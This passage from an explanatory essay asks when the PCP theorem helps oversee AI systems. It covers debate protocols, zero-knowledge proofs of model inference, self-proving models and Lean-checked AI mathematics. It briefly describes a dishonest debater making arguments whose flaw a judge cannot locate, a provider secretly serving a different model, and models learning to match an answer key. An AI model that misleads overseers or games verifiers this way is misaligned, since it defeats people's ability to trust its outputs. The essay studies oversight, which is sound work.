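Barnes sees two ways the problem might be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare, either because they are hard to construct for most false claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She allows that her human debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone may design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. Pfau suggests testing the first possibility with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and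 the judge can't.

Irving's comments also consider an AI debater that uses the PCP theorem's own method. The debater could extend its problem to a polynomial over a finite field, as PCP constructions do, and the polynomial's values would supply as much independent evidence as anyone wanted, so every argument would count as stable. Irving calls this one of the "silly things" ruled out by a further requirement that Alice know the correct answers to her own subclaims. For a question about human judgement, the extra subclaims would concern the polynomial's values at points that match no real question, and neither Alice nor the judge could work those out.

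## Where the theorem does apply to AI systems

The theorem can apply to claims about AI systems that don't depend on anyone's judgement. For example, a company that buys answers from a large model over the internet can't see which model wrote them, and the provider could save money by running a smaller one. A proof could show which model was used, because "this model, given this prompt, returned this answer" is a formal claim with a certificate that a program can check.

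### Proving that a model produced an output

To turn a run of a network into an NP statement, the prover records every intermediate number, and the verifier's program checks that each one follows from earlier ones. Suppose one unit of the network has inputs 2 and 4, weights 3 and −1, and a constant of 1 to add at the end. Its sum is s = 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 + 1 = 3. The unit then replaces a negative sum with 0 and leaves any other sum alone, so its output is y = 3. One equation checks the sum, and three conditions check the last step:

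y ≥ 0
y − s ≥ 0
y × (y − s) = 0

The three conditions together force y to be the larger of s and 0. If s had been −5, an output of 3 would break the third condition, because 3 × 8 is 24 rather than 0, while an output of 0 would meet all three. A large network needs billions of conditions like these for a single answer. The certificate is a list of numbers that satisfies them all.

If the provider wants to keep its weights secret, it can publish a fingerprint of them, as in a hash tree, and prove that some set of weights with this fingerprint turns the prompt into the answer. The weights then become part of the certificate, and a zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier without revealing anything about them beyond the claim. Chiesa and colleagues cite such proofs for networks ranging from image classifiers to large language models, as well as proofs about how a developer trained a model.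 They also describe two audit systems. ZkAudit verifies computations over private models and training data, and OATH certifies that a model's decisions are fair while protecting its users' data. Both work because somebody has written the audit as an ordinary program, and people have to choose the fairness criterion that OATH checks.

Textbook PCPs take far too long to write, so practical systems derive from Kilian's and Micali's work on committing to a proof. The best known are SNARKs, which are short proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. *How to Avoid Debate* describes SNARKs as already widely used.

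The prover does nearly all the work. A model with 100 billion weights uses each weight about once for every token (a fragment of a word) it produces, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ multiplications. At one byte each, the record would take up 100 terabytes. Flock, the system Guan and colleagues used as their benchmark, needed about 20 seconds for a record of two gigabytes. At that speed, a single answer would take more than eleven days, though the comparison is rough because Flock proves a different kind of computation.

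Suppose the verifier opens 200 positions in a hash tree over 10¹⁴ blocks. Each position comes with 47 fingerprints, about 300 kilobytes in all, and a laptop can recompute the 9,400 hashes in a few milliseconds. A real protocol has other messages too, but the verifier still does far less work than it would take to run the model.

Engineers reduce the prover's cost by not recording every multiplication. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a verifier can check a matrix product without redoing it. Suppose the prover claims:

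| | A | B | Claimed product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Second row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 51 |

The last entry should be 50. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies B by them, which gives 5 + 12 = 17 and 7 + 16 = 23. It multiplies A by those results and gets 63 and 143. Multiplying C by 1 and 2 directly gives 63 and 145, so C is wrong. If the verifier had drawn 1 and 0, it would have missed the error, because multiplying by zero removes the second column, which contains the error. If it draws from about a billion values and does its arithmetic modulo a prime of that size, it accepts a wrong product with probability at most about one in a billion.

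Freivalds' check verifies the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices with three million multiplications instead of a billion. Proof systems for neural networks do something similar with the sum-check protocol, so the prover can commit to the million entries of the product without recording the billion multiplications.

Models normally run on rounded decimals, but these proof systems use whole numbers in a finite field, so engineers first convert the network. The proof therefore applies to the converted network, whose answers may occasionally differ from the original's.

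### What a proof of inference leaves out

A proof of inference shows that the provider carried out the computation, but it does not establish that the output is true or safe. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the provider can give a valid proof that the model produced this answer. The same is true if the model gives instructions for making a poison.

Hidden inputs can weaken even the claim that a particular model produced an answer. Providers often add their own instructions to a user's prompt. If the proof keeps these secret, it shows only that some added text makes the model give this answer. For a model that follows instructions well, such text exists for almost any answer, since the provider could tell the model to repeat that answer. The provider can fix this by publishing a fingerprint of its instructions in advance, so that it can't choose new ones for each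 user.

Within these limits, the proofs could be useful for oversight. If independent evaluators have tested a model and recorded the fingerprint of its weights, a proof of inference can show that users' answers come from that same model. The proof doesn't make the tests any better, but a provider could no longer submit one model for testing and quietly sell access to another.

### Models that prove their answers

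A model can also learn to supply a proof that its answer is right, if someone has first defined what "right" means. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such models self-proving. In its example, a model takes two whole numbers up to 10,000 and finds the largest number that divides both, their greatest common divisor.

Suppose the model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. Its proof is a pair of numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier computes 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and confirms that 53 divides both inputs. Any number that divides 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the model had output 1, which also divides both, it would have needed whole numbers a and b such that 212a + 159b = 1. No such pair exists, because 212a + 159b is always a multiple of 53.

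The verifier reads the whole proof and does two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. It never accepts a wrong answer, so its soundness error is zero. The proof is an ordinary NP certificate, checked without sampling, although the definition of a self-proving model also allows verifiers that send random questions over several rounds.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch, and tested it on 1,000 pairs of numbers that it had not seen in training. They compared several ways of teaching it to write proofs:

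| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Examples of answers with valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show the first steps of finding the proof | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for the problem. Models trained with these steps succeeded more often than they could have by merely copying the number of steps in the examples. The reward method's one run took more than a month on a single graphics processor, whereas a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

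The 96.0% is an average over test questions, while the verifier's guarantee holds for every question. In 1,000 typical questions, the best model gives about 960 answers that a user can rely on. Of the other 40, about 26 are correct but lack a valid proof and 14 are wrong, and the verifier rejects them all. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the answer was false, and the user can ask again or use another method.

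A conventional program can do this task almost instantly, finding both the divisor and its proof. Amit and colleagues chose it to show that a model can learn to prove things, and they say the main limitation is the need to train a separate model for each ability. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out another limitation, that such methods depend on "hand-crafted" verifiers and proof systems. This dependence seriously restricts what the models can be asked, but it is also the source of the guarantee, because a person wrote the verifier for a precisely defined task and proved it sound.

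Amit and colleagues report that developers have since widely adopted the practice of rewarding a model when a verifier accepts its answer, including in medical reasoning and robotics. The training method carries over to these fields more easily than the guarantee does. If a program checks medical answers against an answer key, the model may learn to match the key, but there is no key for a new patient, and therefore no verifier.

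### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems already produce difficult claims with certificates that a computer can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed results on 372 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had a machine-checked Lean proof.

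OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

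A proof checker catches mistakes in algebraic steps, so Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he expects most of the release to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Readers who sample passages from manuscripts without Lean proofs can easily miss one wrong sign in 50 pages, as they could in any ordinary text.

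The PCP theorem would apply to the results with Lean proofs, but it would save almost no time, because a computer can quickly check even a very long formal proof in full. Most of the work is in finding and formalising the proof, and a PCP would not shorten either step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* gives OpenAI's figures for its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

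### Does the formal statement say what its readers think?

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that this statement matches the sentence in the manuscript. Small conventions can cause a mismatch. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 10 = 0. Suppose a theorem begins "for every natural number n with n − 10 < 0". A mathematician would take this to cover the numbers from 0 to 9, but in Lean it covers no numbers, because n − 10 is never below 0. The theorem can then have any conclusion, and Lean will accept a proof of a couple of lines.

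OpenAI had released a smaller set of results in August 2026, with ten solutions in a 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no instances of "sorry", the word a Lean author writes in place of a missing proof. The formal proofs therefore have no gaps, but the formal statements could still be mistranslations of the results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, notes that each result has its own Lean certificate, so a reader who wants to check the translation can read the formal statements instead of all 249 pages.

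This saves the reader a lot of work, and it's close to what people hope to get from the PCP theorem. But the saving comes from separating the statement from the proof. The reader still has to read each statement in full, along with any unfamiliar definitions it uses, and sampling words at random would not help.

It also matters who wrote the formal statements. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the model that found the August results also formalised each argument. I don't think this is a reason to distrust those results, since the problems were well known and specialists can compare the Lean version with the established one. The October release is harder to judge. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that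 the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If a model chooses the question, writes the formal statement and proves it, there is no independent version of the question to compare the statement with.

Techno-Science notes that a Lean proof can't show whether a correct statement is new or important, so mathematicians still have to judge both.

### A test for other claims

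A reader can decide whether the theorem bears on another claim about an AI system's work by checking whether the claim is a formal statement with a certificate that a computer can verify without human input.

Suppose an AI system draws up a hospital's rota for the month. The theorem applies to the claim "No nurse works two shifts in a row", and the rota itself is the certificate. "No cheaper rota meets these rules" is just as formal, but it may have no short certificate, because a proof might have to rule out a huge number of alternatives. The theorem doesn't apply to "The nurses will think this rota is fair", because someone has to ask the nurses. A proof system could still help with that kind of claim if a few wrong judgements wouldn't change the answer, but that requires an extra assumption and a different theorem.

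When a certificate exists, it is usually simplest to have a computer check all of it. A computer can read a month's staff rota in a fraction of a second. An encoded proof is worth the extra work when the certificate is too long for the verifier to read, such as the record of a large model's run, or when the prover has to keep part of it secret, such as the model's weights.
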